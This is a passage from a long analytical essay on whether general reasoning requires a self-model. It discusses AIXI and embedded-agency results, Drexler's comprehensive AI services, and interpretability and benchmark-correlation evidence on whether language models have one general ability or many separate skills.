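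Ordinary computers can have a similar problem. A predictor that simulates every possible opponent that takes up to one second per move will itself take much longer than a second, so the opponents it simulates don't include a copy of itself. Raising the limit to an hour doesn't help, because the predictor becomes slower too.

Each AIXI could still predict the other reasonably well. Demski and Garrabrant explain that AIXI's total prediction loss can exceed any computable predictor's by only a limited amount. Against a predictor whose program is 20 bits long, the extra loss is at most 20 bits, however long the game lasts. But the known guarantees about how well AIXI acts, rather than predicts, assume that the true environment is on its list.

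Game theorists say that a player's beliefs have a "grain of truth" if they give some probability to what the other players really do. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein showed how to meet this condition in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. Such questions usually lead to contradictions, since a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids them by answering at random in these cases. Agents with access to it can consider environments that contain other agents as powerful as themselves.

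This solution needs only third-person facts about agents of the players' kind, so neither player has to recognise itself. A player can have a perfect description of such an agent, as a hypothesis about its opponent, without any information that the description also fits the player.

### Predicting its own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to make it predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied this version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It combines actions and observations in a single sequence and looks for rules that generate both. People had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

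The change affects how the agent learns. Ordinary AIXI updates a program's weight only according to how well it predicts the agent's observations and rewards, while joint AIXI also counts how well it predicts the agent's actions. Suppose that program A describes the environment perfectly but gives each action the agent takes a probability of 0.5. Program B predicts every action with certainty but gives the true observation a probability of only 0.9 each time. If they start with equal weights, after ten steps B's weight is 2¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 357, times A's, even though A describes the environment more accurately.

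If the actions came from a program on joint AIXI's list, some other program would eventually win by predicting both the actions and the environment correctly. But joint AIXI is uncomputable, so its list needn't include a program that generates its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Their main negative result uses an environment that just repeats each action back to the agent, a pattern a person would spot almost at once. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this pattern, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct responses shrinks to zero.

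They also show that if joint AIXI's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 at every step, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class, even if an adversary picks the actions. Without rescaling, the probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs on its list stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

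Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave in practice, because it might never choose the actions that make it fail. Wyeth and Hutter think a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is more promising, since it can predict agents like itself and avoids the problems they describe. This version still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would handle self-improvement.

The negative result counts against the view that a self-model always helps. Ordinary AIXI learns the repeating environment easily, and the agent has difficulty only when it also tries to predict its own actions.

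### Why an embedded reasoner might need a self-model

Chattopadhyay argues that a system belongs in its own model because it is part of its world, but this doesn't explain why an incomplete model must include the system. A complete model would include it, but no system inside the world can have one because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, it would need a model of itself as big as the whole system.

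There are three good reasons to include at least some information about itself:

- Its own activity affects what happens. AIXI's chosen actions are its only influence on the environment. A real machine also uses power, gives off heat and gets in people's way. If unit 7, the warehouse robot, drains its battery by planning for too long, it may be unable to carry out the plan.
- Its computation is limited. AIXI considers everything, so it never has to decide what to think about. A real reasoner has to stop thinking in time to act, and it can do this better if it knows how long its methods take and where they tend to go wrong.
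- The world can change it. Someone may damage it, copy it or offer it an upgrade. To judge an upgrade, it has to predict how a different version of itself would behave.

In his 1965 essay "Matter, Mind and Models", Minsky argued that a problem solver must keep track of its own progress. This argument is the closest to the point about limited computation. It is plausible for a hard problem that can be attacked in several ways, because a solver that records that one method has failed for an hour, and that two hours remain, can switch to another. In Chattopadhyay's account, Minsky also thought that a system could understand itself partly through models of its own self-models.

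But a program that proves theorems in a closed domain could use such a record just as well. Minsky's reason doesn't restrict the claim to open-world reasoning, and it supports knowledge of one's own computation more than self-identification.

Another argument starts from living things such as bacteria, which keep their internal chemistry steady while their surroundings change. An agent that has to survive accidents and opponents for a long time must also maintain itself, so it has to distinguish itself from its surroundings and use resources for its own upkeep. But a bacterium does this through chemical feedback, without a model of itself. The argument therefore shows that such an agent must maintain itself, but it supports a self-model only where the threats are too varied for fixed feedback to handle.

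Some kinds of self-knowledge can make decisions worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10, and takes the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 is better. If the agent can search long enough for proofs about its own program, it takes the $5.

The trouble comes from the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent proves this, it takes the $5. The statement is then true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The agent can prove that a proof of the statement would make it true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself.

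AIXI avoids this trap because it treats its actions as free inputs. An embedded agent that knows its own program needs some other way to consider actions that it won't take.

### Self-prediction as a substitute for planning

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called Self-AIXI. Its self-model predicts its own actions from what it has done so far. The agent judges an action by estimating the reward it would get if it took that action and then behaved as its self-model predicts.

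This can replace a lot of planning. With two possible actions and 20 steps to go, AIXI has to search more than a million sequences of actions for the best plan, and more once it allows for different responses from the environment. Self-AIXI compares only two estimates, one for each action it could take now. By those estimates, its choice is at least as good as what it predicted it would do. It then learns from that choice, so its next prediction of its own behaviour includes the improvement.

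Catt and colleagues note that programs like MuZero do something similar when they train a network to predict the good moves their search finds. If that is enough for a self-model, some board-game programs already have one, though they can make these predictions without identifying the moves as their own.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's shrinks to zero as Self-AIXI gains experience. The proof relies on two main assumptions. Self-AIXI's own policy must be among those it considers, and that policy must be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that one unusual action mustn't leave Self-AIXI in situations where it falls much further short of the best possible performance. They expect the second assumption to hold outside some exotic cases, but they haven't proved it.

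If it does hold, self-prediction is sufficient but not necessary for reaching AIXI's level of performance, because AIXI reaches that level without it. Self-prediction can still be useful when computation is limited. In experiments with practical approximations, the self-predicting agent beat the planning agent in three environments and matched it in two.

Self-AIXI's self-model wouldn't solve the anvil problem either. Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI treats its own policy and the environment as independent. It therefore can't use what it learns about how the workshop's computer works to predict its own choices.

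### Playing against a twin

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) remove this independence in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents consider whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour and its surroundings. The agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

This matters when an agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose each can cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that thinks the copy's choice is independent of its own will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the copy does. But if the agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the copy will make the same choice, cooperating has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while defecting has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1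 × 5 = 1.4. Both agents then cooperate and get 3 points each instead of 1.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. The agent's choice is evidence about the copy's choice but doesn't cause it, and according to causal decision theory only the effects of a choice should count. Still, two agents that take this evidence into account do better against each other than two that don't.

The framework's guarantees hold only if the true universe is among those the agent considers. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition with reflective oracles, so their agents are ideal too. The agents also favour simple universes, and a universe with similar agents has a shorter description, so they expect others to be similar to themselves.

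These results show what agents can gain by including themselves in their model of the world, but not that every capable agent must do so. The version of the agent that plans optimally doesn't use its predictions of its own actions when planning. And a designer who knew about the copy in advance could program both agents to cooperate.

### Proofs that selves are necessary

Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, does claim to prove necessity. He asks how to find public evidence of human-like consciousness, not what general reasoning requires, but his theorems are about abilities that any agent might need. He describes three orders of self and considers each necessary for a different ability.

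A first-order self separates what the agent did from what it merely observed. Suppose unit 7's battery warning light has a test button. The robot should stop if the light comes on by itself, but carry on if it has just pressed the button. The light looks the same in both cases, so the robot has to keep some record of whether it turned the light on.

According to Bennett's theorem, an agent's internal state must contain such a tag if the agent can do better by using this information. "Can do better" has to mean "does better", since an agent could lack the tag and do worse. Read this way, the theorem is convincing but requires very little. AIXI already has such a tag because its actions and observations arrive through separate channels, but this minimal representation of itself doesn't include where its computer is.

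A second-order self is the agent's model of how its audience interprets it. Bennett's theorem uses a game in which a speaker sends one bit to a listener. The listener either reads bits correctly or flips them, with equal probability, and the speaker doesn't know which. A speaker that can't respond to feedback succeeds at most half the time, but one that can send a test message and see how the listener reads it can succeed every time by flipping its real message when necessary.

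The proof shows that the speaker must use the feedback. Bennett adds that this requires a second-order self, but a tiny program could follow the rule "if the test came back flipped, flip the message". It would store one bit about the listener and wouldn't need to represent the listener's view of the speaker. Counting that bit as a second-order self would weaken the claim, because almost any device that calibrates itself would then have one.

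A third-order self lets an agent commit its future self in a way that others can recognise. In Bennett's trust game, one player can give up some of its payoff to remove its option of cheating before the other decides whether to trust it. Without this move, the second player does not trust the first in the only equilibrium. If the loss is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which the first player commits itself and the second trusts it.

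It's again unclear why making the commitment requires a self-model. A program could accept the loss and delete its cheating option because its designers told it to. Trust doesn't always require a commitment either. In Bennett's simulations, free promises alone produced no trust in the basic game, but they produced trust 63 percent of the time when some players were honest and others were liars.

Nayebi notes that Bennett's wider framework relies on extra assumptions, including some about representation and incentives. Nayebi's own approach may offer a better route to a necessity proof. He shows that an agent that performs well on tasks drawn from several regimes must keep track of which regime it is in. If the regimes were "my camera works" and "my camera is damaged", the agent would seem to need information about its own condition. But it would need only the information that the tasks test,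 and it wouldn't have to identify the camera as its own.

### Where the need comes from

AIXI suggests that generality alone doesn't create a need for a self-model. Being part of the world doesn't create that need either. A thermostat is part of the room it heats, and the warmth of its electronics can affect its readings. Its makers can measure this effect once and subtract a fixed amount. Since this is the only way the thermostat's presence matters, it needs no model of itself.

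The combination is harder to prepare for. A system that pursues many unfamiliar goals inside the world will meet cases where success depends on its own computation, physical condition or future choices, and its makers can't list all those cases in advance. The system then has to learn the relevant facts about itself or do badly at those goals. This is the best argument for the open-world claim, but it is informal. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* can't prove the claim, because it assumes an environment separate from the agent.

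A narrow system can also need to account for its own effects on its world, to some extent. A program that forecasts demand on its own power supply has only one task, but it must include the power its own computing uses. Opponents can create part of this need too. A poker program, for example, may have to account for what its rivals have learned from its past play.

The argument makes a good case that a broad, embedded system needs facts about its own computation and condition, but a weaker case that it needs to identify itself, since the changed version of AIXI could protect its computer without knowing that it was the computer. However, that agent needed engineers to interfere with its circuits before it met anything dangerous, whereas a system that knew which machine it was could learn to protect its computer by watching an anvil land on someone else's.

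## Drexler's AI services: general capability assembled from narrow parts

A large set of narrow programs threatens the self-model claim only if somebody can join them into a general reasoner. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described how engineers might do this. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of AI systems that each do a particular kind of task, so no single system has to be good at everything. Some translate, some design aircraft, and some build new systems when a task comes up that the existing ones can't do.

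Drexler argued against the idea that advanced AI would arrive as one agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more intelligent. His proposal is the most developed engineering version of the bundle view, though he wasn't writing about self-models. If general capability is just a collection of narrow services, then every program that does its task without a self-model shows that another part of general capability doesn't need one. Defenders of the self-model claim could no longer simply reply that chess is only one narrow task. They would have to name something that general reasoning needs and the collection lacks.

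### Services that build services

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that does a limited job with limited resources in a limited time. A service can still have broad knowledge. For example, a translation system that knows a great deal of chemistry and history qualifies because its job ends when it returns the translated text.

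The collection becomes general because it includes the service of developing new services. Drexler divides this work into smaller jobs that different services could do, such as finding out what the user wants, choosing a design, training and testing the new system, and upgrading it later. In a talk, Drexler (2018) said that "comprehensive" in "Comprehensive AI Services" plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

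The collection also needs a way to match tasks to services. Drexler pictures a space in which similar tasks are close together and each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor. A neural network could turn each request and each service into a list of numbers, and a search program could find the service closest to the request.

Suppose the lists contain only two numbers, one for language and one for images. A request to describe a photograph is (0.6, 0.8). The translation service is (1, 0), the face recogniser is (0, 1) and the captioning service is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.6 for translation, 0.8 for face recognition and 0.96 for captioning, so the request goes to the captioning service. Real lists are much longer, but Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the 100 closest matches among more than ten million lists in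 milliseconds.

If there were no captioning service, the search would pick the face recogniser, which can't describe a photograph. The collection therefore needs a way to detect when a request falls in a gap between the tiles, so that a system that trains new services can take over. Drexler treats this system as a larger tile, but a slower one because it needs data and computing time before it can do the new task. He imagines research services behind it that are even broader and slower.

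### Improvement without self-modification

Drexler points out that people use "intelligent" for two abilities, calling a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve those problems very well. AI developers routinely separate the two abilities. A training program does the learning, and the system it produces can then work for years without learning further.

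A collection can therefore gain new abilities even though none of its members modifies itself. A development service adds a capability by building another system, without changing its own code. Drexler illustrates central learning with a fleet of self-driving cars that don't learn individually. If 1,000 cars each drive 100 kilometres a day, the developer receives 100,000 kilometres of experience daily, uses it to train and test better software, and sends that software to every car.

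Drexler's scheme weakens one argument for self-models, that a system has to predict how a changed version of itself would behave before it is upgraded. A testing service can instead compare version 6 with version 7 on the same tasks. The comparison requires third-person facts about both versions, but version 6 doesn't need to represent itself as version 6 or as something that might be replaced.

Drexler also writes that a world-beating Go system need not "know" that it is playing a game, whereas Hofstadter had expected a champion chess program to get bored with chess. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero support Drexler on this point, but they are evidence only about the parts. No Go program can show that the parts together can cope with open-ended tasks, or that whatever joins them also lacks a self-model, and the collection would refute the self-model claim only if both were true.

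### A drug project, handover by handover

Drexler uses biomedical research as an example of a task that looks like one job but consists of many. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of it as a single task for one system to learn.

Suppose that a small project uses four services. The first reads the scientific literature, the second predicts the shapes of proteins and finds molecules that might bind to them, the third plans how to make those molecules, and the fourth designs clinical trials. None of them has a self-model. (All the figures below are invented.)

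The literature service suggests blocking a certain protein, and two structure predictors are available. The first is right 90 percent of the time for common types of protein but 50 percent for rare ones. The second is right 70 percent of the time for both. If four out of five requests involve common types, the first is more accurate overall, at 82 percent against 70. But this protein is a rare type, so the project should use the second.

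That predictor proposes 200 molecules, and the synthesis planner finds a way to make 60 of them. The other 140 may be impossible to make, or the planner may lack the right reactions. Suppose chemists have checked the planner's past failures and found that they could make three in ten of those molecules. About 42 of the 140 are then probably usable, so a project that discards all 140 loses about 42 of its 102 usable candidates. The planner doesn't need to detect this blind spot itself if whoever reads its results knows about it.

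Someone also has to keep track of changes in how the services behave. Suppose the structure predictor's developers upgrade it after it has scored 120 of the 200 molecules. If the new version gives higher scores to everything, the last 80 molecules will look better just because they were scored after the upgrade.

Before the trial, a checking service reviews the evidence that blocking the protein will help patients. The literature service and the checker are each wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1 percent of the time. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, that figure could be as high as 10 percent. The trial designer therefore needs to know how often each service fails and what the services have in common.

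This knowledge could be in any of three places:

| Where the knowledge is | How the project uses it | What this means for the self-model claim |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A manager chooses the services and notices the upgrade | A human with a self-model does part of the reasoning, so the services alone are not a counterexample |
| A directory | Records list each service's abilities, error rates and version | The collection has third-person facts about its parts, without self-identification |
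| A coordinating system | Software chooses services, follows their progress and changes the plan | The coordinator may need information about its own limits |

Drexler expects people to keep doing some of this work, and he says human oversight is part of the task in areas such as clinical treatment. That may well be the best way to develop drugs, but because people took part, a successful project wouldn't show that the services could work without a self-model.

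He also counts coordination as a service, and this is the most obvious place to look for a self-model. The drug project needs the record of goals, resources and progress that Minsky thought a problem solver must keep. But a log can hold that record, using the same form of entry for every service, such as "synthesis planner, job 14, three hours left".

Some problems seem to require more than a log. For example, if the coordinator searches the directory for help with planning the project and the best match is the coordinator itself, it could keep passing the job to itself forever. The directory can prevent this by applying the same rule to every service, including the coordinator. It labels each job with the services that have already handled it and never sends the job back to any of them.

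A harder case is a report that coordinator 3 keeps sending rare proteins to the wrong predictor. If coordinator 3 reads the report without recognizing that it is coordinator 3, it may avoid coordinator 3 in future and keep making the same mistake. But a monitoring service could also read the report and replace coordinator 3. In a collection of services, one service's knowledge of another can substitute for self-knowledge, whereas a robot working alone has no other service to rely on.

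The collection contains a lot of information about its own abilities and current activity, but it's less clear that it identifies itself. If the directory also lists a rival company's services, it needs a mark to show which ones the coordinator is allowed to use, and this mark partly serves the same purpose as the word "ours". Although a defender could call the mark a simple self-model, it wouldn't distinguish general reasoning from many narrow jobs, because a delivery company's software marks its own vans in the same way.

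### Tasks that nobody foresaw

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, doubted that services could handle tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People use common sense for these tasks, and Alexander suspected that it comes from understanding thousands of different subjects. A service that trains new systems would have little data for such tasks and, in an emergency, little time.

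According to Alexander, Drexler accepts that such tasks may need a new kind of AI that has a fairly complete model of the world, can reason across many subjects and can learn on the spot. Drexler still calls this a service because he doesn't think it has to be an agent. That is a reasonable answer to the question of whether advanced AI must be an agent, but it doesn't help the bundle view. Such a system would be a general reasoner even if we called it a service, and we can learn very little from a Go program's success about what it would need.

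The service that develops other services raises the same problem. It must handle tasks its builders never listed, so it isn't a narrow system in the usual sense. Drexler can reply that its work also divides into narrow jobs, and he notes that programs could already outperform people at designing some parts of neural networks. But somebody has to divide up an unfamiliar problem before the narrow services can start. Drexler expected that a related job, deciding what range of designs a program should search, would depend on human insight for some time.

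Defenders of the scope reply can therefore say that a collection of specialists lacks the ability to make sense of an unfamiliar problem. That ability isn't obviously a self-model, though. Suppose patients in the drug trial who work night shifts start having vivid nightmares, and the closest service in the directory analyses sleep recordings. The directory can record how closely each past request matched its service and how often matches as poor as this one led to failure. If nine in ten such matches failed, the request should go to a person or a development service. Information about the collection's limits is essential here, but ordinary records can provide it.

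### Integration against assembly

Shah made a different objection, that a single integrated agent would eventually outperform services at most tasks. He expected services to come first, because they need less computing power. But in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already overtaken systems that engineers assembled from separate parts.

Drexler answered by asking what goal anyone could use to train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. He also argued that separate parts make it easier to reuse skills. A driving system rarely encounters a child chasing a ball into the road, but a service that predicts how children behave could learn this behavior from playgrounds. In emails that Shah published, Drexler said that integrated agents seem simple only because people imagine their complicated machinery hidden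 in a closed box.

He also cited a translation network containing thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component selected a few experts for each fragment of a sentence, and during training the experts came to specialise in different aspects of the text. This is good evidence that dividing labour is useful. But engineers trained the experts together, so the network also shows that an integrated system can have specialised parts without anyone building them separately.

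Text prediction later proved to be an answer to Drexler's question about the training goal, because one language model could learn about both organic chemistry and ancient Greek from that single goal. Drexler has since said that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models weaken his argument about complexity significantly, though not decisively. He still thinks the services model describes AI in use fairly well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs.

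Cost is one reason integration did so well. If training a separate system for each task cost $10 million, and a general model cost $1 billion plus $1 million to adapt it to each task, then 50 tasks would cost $500 million with separate systems and $1.05 billion with the general model. For 1,000 tasks, separate systems would cost $10 billion and the general model $2 billion. At these invented prices, the general model is cheaper from 112 tasks upwards. Running costs can favour specialised systems, because a small model for one job usually needs less computing power per use.

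Narrow services could still share some of what they learn. A reader called jvmncs, commenting on Shah's summary, described a shared language service that classifiers, a spelling corrector and a translator would all use, and that would learn from their errors. Shah broadly agreed, but expected the shared part to become harder for people to understand. Modern general models resemble this arrangement in some ways, since many products depend on what one network has learned.

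Shah was largely right about how developers would build broad systems. This doesn't show that those systems need self-models, but it does weaken the argument from narrow successes, because nobody produced a language model by adding Go programs together. (A single network may still contain many separate skills, which is a question about language models themselves.)

### General models with tools and sub-agents

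Since 2025, AI companies have increasingly deployed general models in ways that look like Drexler's picture. A coding agent has tools and stored notes, and may give parts of a job to sub-agents, which are often copies of the same model with different instructions. Drexler's account therefore fits how companies use these models better than how they train them.

The software around a model can greatly affect its performance, as GPT-6 Astra's scores with two different harnesses showed. But the better harness didn't add a collection of specialists, so the result is stronger evidence that careful assembly helps than that general capability is a bundle of narrow parts.

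Wei Dai, another commenter on Shah's summary, had asked why someone couldn't create a general agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and giving both internet access. Shah replied that such a system would differ from the agents Drexler had in mind, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal. Today's agents look quite like the one Dai described. Even without such training, a system that carries out its own plans for days has to keep track of its budget and what it has already changed.

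Readers of Alexander's review noticed that some tools have a similar need even if they only give advice. An investment service may move the market when its clients follow its recommendations, and its later analysis of prices must account for the size of that effect. However, a table of its clients' trades could supply this information without identifying the service as the source of the advice.

Self-identification is more useful when a coordinator and its sub-agents are copies of one model. Suppose a general model runs the drug project and detects that the sub-agent reading the literature sometimes invents references. If it has identified the sub-agent as a copy of itself, it has a reason to check the references in its own summary too. Otherwise, the invented references are evidence only that the sub-agent is unreliable. The project could get the same protection from a separate service that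 checks every system's references against a library catalogue.

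## Language models: one general ability or many separate skills?

Someone had to join Drexler's services together, but a language model is a single network that is broad from the start. Language models are therefore the first broad artificial systems on which anyone can test the bundle view. The view may be right if such a network uses a great many separate skills, but it is probably wrong if one mechanism accounts for most of the network's performance on most tasks.

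Some researchers trace how a network solves a particular problem, and they often find a messy collection of special-case rules. Others compare many models on many tests, and they find that a model that is good at one test is usually good at the others. A psychologist's 1916 experiment with dice shows that both findings can be true, even though they seem to conflict.

### A bag of rules for subtraction

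A child who learns column subtraction can use the same procedure for any pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied whether four language models learn such a procedure or memorise answers. They concluded that the models do something in between.

The researchers first tested which components mattered for arithmetic. They gave the model a problem such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's activity with its activity during a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the right answer, 158, much less likely, they counted the component as important. In Llama3-8B, the main model in the study, a few attention heads (components that copy information from one position in the text to another) brought the numbers and the operator to the final position. Layers of neurons (simple units) in the second half of the network then produced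 the answer. When the researchers set everything outside this circuit to its average activity, the circuit kept 96 percent of the model's performance.

Next they examined single neurons. About 200 in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high performance. Many responded to recognisable patterns. One was most active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to even numbers, to certain digits or to a certain remainder after division. The researchers matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

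No single rule gives the answer, but a few can quickly narrow the possibilities. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two favour 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 fits the third. The real network adds up many small effects of this kind, in no particular order.

Nikankin and colleagues then tested this explanation by removing neurons in two ways:

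- They removed all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on problems that the rule covers fell by 29 points on average, from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the covered problems because other rules also favoured the right answer.
- They took one problem at a time and removed neurons whose rules applied to it. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In a second model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

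The model's mistakes also fit this account. Many relevant rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but together they supported the right answer slightly less strongly.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers chose the categories of rule themselves, as they acknowledge. They also studied models that treat a number like 226 as one symbol, which makes a digit-by-digit method harder to learn.

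### Rules or a clock?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three similar models and found something much more like an algorithm. The models represent each number by its position on several circles and a line. On the circle that repeats every 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding these angles gives 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 100 supply other information about the answer.

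To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the network's activity for a number with their mathematical description of it. The description restored the right answer about 86 percent as strongly as the real activity did for addition, but only 66 percent as strongly for multiplying by 1.5. They couldn't find the exact step where the network combines the two angles, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods.

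The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even answers could implement a special-case rule or detect a position on the circle that repeats every 2. The relative importance of the two mechanisms also seems to vary between models. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), by Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, the most clock-like part of the number representation accounted for 84 percent of the effect on answers in Llama3.1-8B but only 23 percent in Gemma4-12B.

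Finding a step that carries the one inside a language model would be evidence against the view that the model adds using a bag of unordered rules. A published benchmark had treated a carrying feature in two-digit addition as plausible, but *Parasite Features* (2026) gives it as an example of a feature that can change the answer by a spurious route. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also reports no valid way to intervene on carries, but notes that one may exist.

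A stronger model may use several complete procedures. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) predicts how a model's accuracy at addition should fall as the numbers get longer if it always adds the same way. Gemini Flash and DeepSeek followed the predicted curve, while Gemini Pro's errors were erratic. Pro's accuracy also followed the curve when the prompt made it use one digit-by-digit method. The paper attributes the erratic errors to Pro using different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. This evidence is indirect, since nobody looked inside the model, but a single adding procedure would not easily explain the results.

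Language models can also use several methods for problems outside ordinary arithmetic. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) identified four in one model, including copying an earlier answer and recognising an element that leaves others unchanged, and tested them by intervening on the model.

### The same problem in three forms

If a model had one general procedure for multiplication, it should matter little whether the problem comes in symbols, in Python code or in a short story about apples. A person who can read all three would find them about equally hard. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three small models the same 2,520 multiplications in each form:

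| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Larger models show this unevenness too, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with research mathematics and the ARC games. But it doesn't show that the models have a separate skill for each form. Naganna and colleagues found that a small set of rule neurons in the later layers serves all three forms. They took problems that a model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none.

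They conclude that the failures come from how the shared neurons respond, not from separate circuits. This may go a little too far, because the network has largely worked out the answer by these layers, so the transplant may only deliver a finished answer. The transplant still shows that the same neurons can deliver the answer whatever form the problem takes.

Juan and colleagues asked a similar question about sums in text and sums in pictures. They found a small part of Gemma4-12B's activity that controls the answer, so that swapping it between two problems swaps the answers. The part found for text worked only about half as well for images, and vice versa, with an average recovery of 53.2 percent. Rotating and rescaling it raised the average to 91.4 percent. That is good evidence that the two representations share a common structure, although the researchers, not the network, supplied the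 rotation. Two separate mechanisms could have learned the same structure because numbers have the same relations to each other in text and pictures.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude shares features more broadly, using some of the same internal features for English, French and Chinese. The evidence from inside the networks is therefore mixed. A model can use a collection of rules for arithmetic and still reuse those rules for symbols, code and stories.

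### Scores that rise together

The case for one general ability comes mostly from test scores. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, with an average correlation between tests of about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain this pattern. The largest is a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ.

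Language models show the same pattern more strongly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor, strongly related to all ten, accounted for 75 percent of the variance. An earlier analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), put the share at 65.6 percent across 12 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a sample of 591 models.

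Researchers disagree about whether one factor is enough. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 percent of the variance, but up to three factors are larger than chance would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changing populations of models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a first component that explains 90 percent of the variance for 19 models, but a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge. That correlation may come from as few as five models, so it's weak evidence that the two skills are independent.

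The research organisation Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number for general capability. The index combines 41 benchmarks, although few models have been tested on all of them. Suppose an old model scores 80 percent on an easy benchmark and 30 percent on a medium one, while a new model scores 70 percent on the medium benchmark and 20 percent on a hard one. The one benchmark they share is enough to link all the scores. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability by fitting all the scores at once.

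This works only if models that do better on the medium benchmark also tend to do better on the hard one. If the medium benchmark tested translation, the hard one tested geometry, and the two skills were unrelated, the old model's translation score would not help predict its geometry score. The index would still produce a number, but it would mean very little. A champion Go program would have no sensible place on the scale, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain.

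Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* checked the assumption on 15 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a coding test predicts a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts another coding test. The pattern is weaker in the raw data behind the index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captures about half the variance in that data.

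Epoch AI points out that comparing models from different years inflates these figures. Among children aged 4 to 16, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, but no common ability produces them. Newer language models likewise tend to beat older ones on almost everything. Size may have a similar effect. In the study of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A developer who spends ten times as much on training could improve a thousand unrelated skills at once, so their scores would rise together.

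### Thomson's dice

Even without differences in age or size, correlated scores don't require a general ability. The psychologist Charles Spearman had argued that they did, at least when the correlations formed a certain regular pattern. *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) used dice to produce the same pattern without a general factor.

Thomson imagined 36 boys taking ten tests. For each boy, he and his students threw 145 dice and added up certain dice to get each test score. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five, so no die was common to all ten. The scores still passed Spearman's test for a general factor.

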